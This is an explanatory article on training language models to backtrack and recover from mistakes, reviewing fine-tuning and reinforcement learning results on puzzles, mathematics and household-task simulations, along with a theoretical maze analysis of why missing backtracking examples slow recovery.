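Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9% on Countdown, a better result than when the model was first fine-tuned on traces with no backtracks. On Arc-1D, reinforcement learning alone reached only 23.4%, compared with 90.1% after fine-tuning on traces with no backtracks. Those traces showed the model which rules to try, which evidently mattered far more than knowing how to recover from mistakes. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning alone made no progress because the model never solved a puzzle and so had no success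 to reinforce.

Training to back up therefore seems to help most when the task needs a long search with visible dead ends and when reinforcement learning follows the demonstrations. A Countdown player left with 15 and 4 can see at once that they can't make 36, and a Sudoku player who enters a wrong digit eventually finds a cell with no legal digit. When the path to the answer is short, training on extra wrong turns teaches the model to take unnecessary detours.

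### Do the traces have to be correct?

The traces apparently don't have to reach the right answer. Cai and colleagues sorted short traces from models already trained by reinforcement learning into those with right answers and those with wrong ones. After fine-tuning on either set and further reinforcement learning, models improved or declined on the same tasks, with one exception among those compared. On Countdown, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.5% and 40.5%. These traces had no planted backtracks, but Gandhi and colleagues found the same when they primed Llama with backtracking traces whose solutions were all wrong.

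The traces do have to match the question. When Cai and colleagues shuffled their best backtracking traces so that each was paired with the wrong puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly improved the models. The shuffled traces still included "Wait" and returned to earlier steps, but they used numbers from other puzzles. The models learned to do the same, and reinforcement learning could not undo it. Imitating the form of backtracking is evidently not enough, although a model can learn from a failed attempt at the right puzzle.

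### Do the gains extend beyond puzzles?

For mathematics, a program can't list every wrong turn as it can for Countdown. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the worked solutions in the MATH training set so that each contained one error, a remark pointing it out and a recovery. After training on these, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of the test problems, compared with 20.8% after training on the original solutions. The rewriting may have helped in other ways, since text from a strong model can be easier to learn from than a textbook's terse solution. A fairer control would use solutions rewritten by the same model without added errors.

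The results from flawed openings are stronger evidence for mathematics, because they cover several benchmarks and larger models. Xu and colleagues also tried their method on ALFWorld, a text simulation in which a model carries out household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A weaker model chose the actions that made up the flawed opening. With their method, Qwen2.5-7B completed 88.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms and 96.3% in familiar ones, compared with 79.9% and 80.7% after ordinary GRPO. These gains are much larger than those in mathematics, perhaps because a bad action changes the room and the model has to deal with the result.

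Backtracking can also make models safer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* describes work in which models with 2 and 8 billion parameters learned to back out of unsafe responses. Fine-tuning on this behavior made them safer than fine-tuning on safe responses alone.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affected backtracking, using 80 problems and 100 attempts at each. Supervised fine-tuning increased the average trace length from 7,148 tokens to 8,361, mostly by lengthening failed attempts, which suggests that the model had copied the long-winded style of its examples. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average length, but it made successful traces longer and reduced the number of backtracks in failed ones.

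The paper concludes that reinforcement learning moved backtracking toward problems the model could solve. Successful traces would also get longer if the model simply began to solve harder problems, but then only the hardest problems would remain among the failures, and we would expect more backtracks there, not fewer. At least part of the shift therefore looks like a real change in behavior.

### What a working remedy reveals about the cause

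Even if training on corrections makes a model back up, a lack of corrections may not have been the original problem. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, show when we could conclude that it was. They analyze a very simple model that looks for a target in a maze with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ pairs of points, and $L$ parallel links join the two points in each pair. After pretraining, the model moves at random along the links available to it.

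Fine-tuning on the shortest paths to the targets makes the model go straight ahead once it is moving forward. But those paths never return from a dead end, so the model's behavior on the way back stays random. At the near end of each pair, one link leads back and $L$ lead forward again. With $L = 5$, the model has a one-in-six chance of continuing back. Otherwise it turns forward and, because of the fine-tuning, goes all the way to the dead end again.

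The expected time to find a target is therefore proportional to $W L^K$. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step, teaches the model to keep going back once it has turned around, which makes the expected time proportional to $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 pairs and five links, the trained model needed about 900 steps, while $L^K = 5^{15}$ is about 30 billion.

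Fine-tuning another model on the trained model's traces makes it equally efficient, so next-token training can teach backtracking if the text contains it. A program that stops the model from crossing the same link twice in the same direction also removes the exponential delay, without teaching the model anything new. The original training, the fine-tuning and the program are quite different remedies for the same fault, so the success of any one of them cannot identify the fault.

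In this maze, the missing backtracking examples cause the poor recovery by construction. The model's next move depends only on the link it has just crossed, so a long history of errors cannot affect that move the way it can in a language model through self-conditioning. The proof shows that a lack of backtracking in the training text is enough to cause very poor recovery. It does not show that this is why large models keep their wrong answers, especially reasoning models, whose training text is full of corrections.

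The experiments with flawed openings further narrow the possible explanations. Kim and colleagues' control model also practiced on its own text and had groups with mixed results, yet it recovered no better than before. Practice on its own output was therefore not enough, and the model needed to encounter bad openings often. In Xu and colleagues' tests, training on errors from a different model worked better than training on the model's own earlier errors. If the main problem were a mismatch with the model's own writing, its own errors should have been better practice, although they came from an early version and may have become too easy to correct.

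Kim and colleagues used a reward that depended only on the final answer. Outcome rewards like this can teach recovery when training starts from positions where recovery is needed. They may still encourage early commitment in ordinary training, where a model starts from the question and may rarely need to recover. A model could also become better at leaving a wrong approach while choosing its first one just as hastily.
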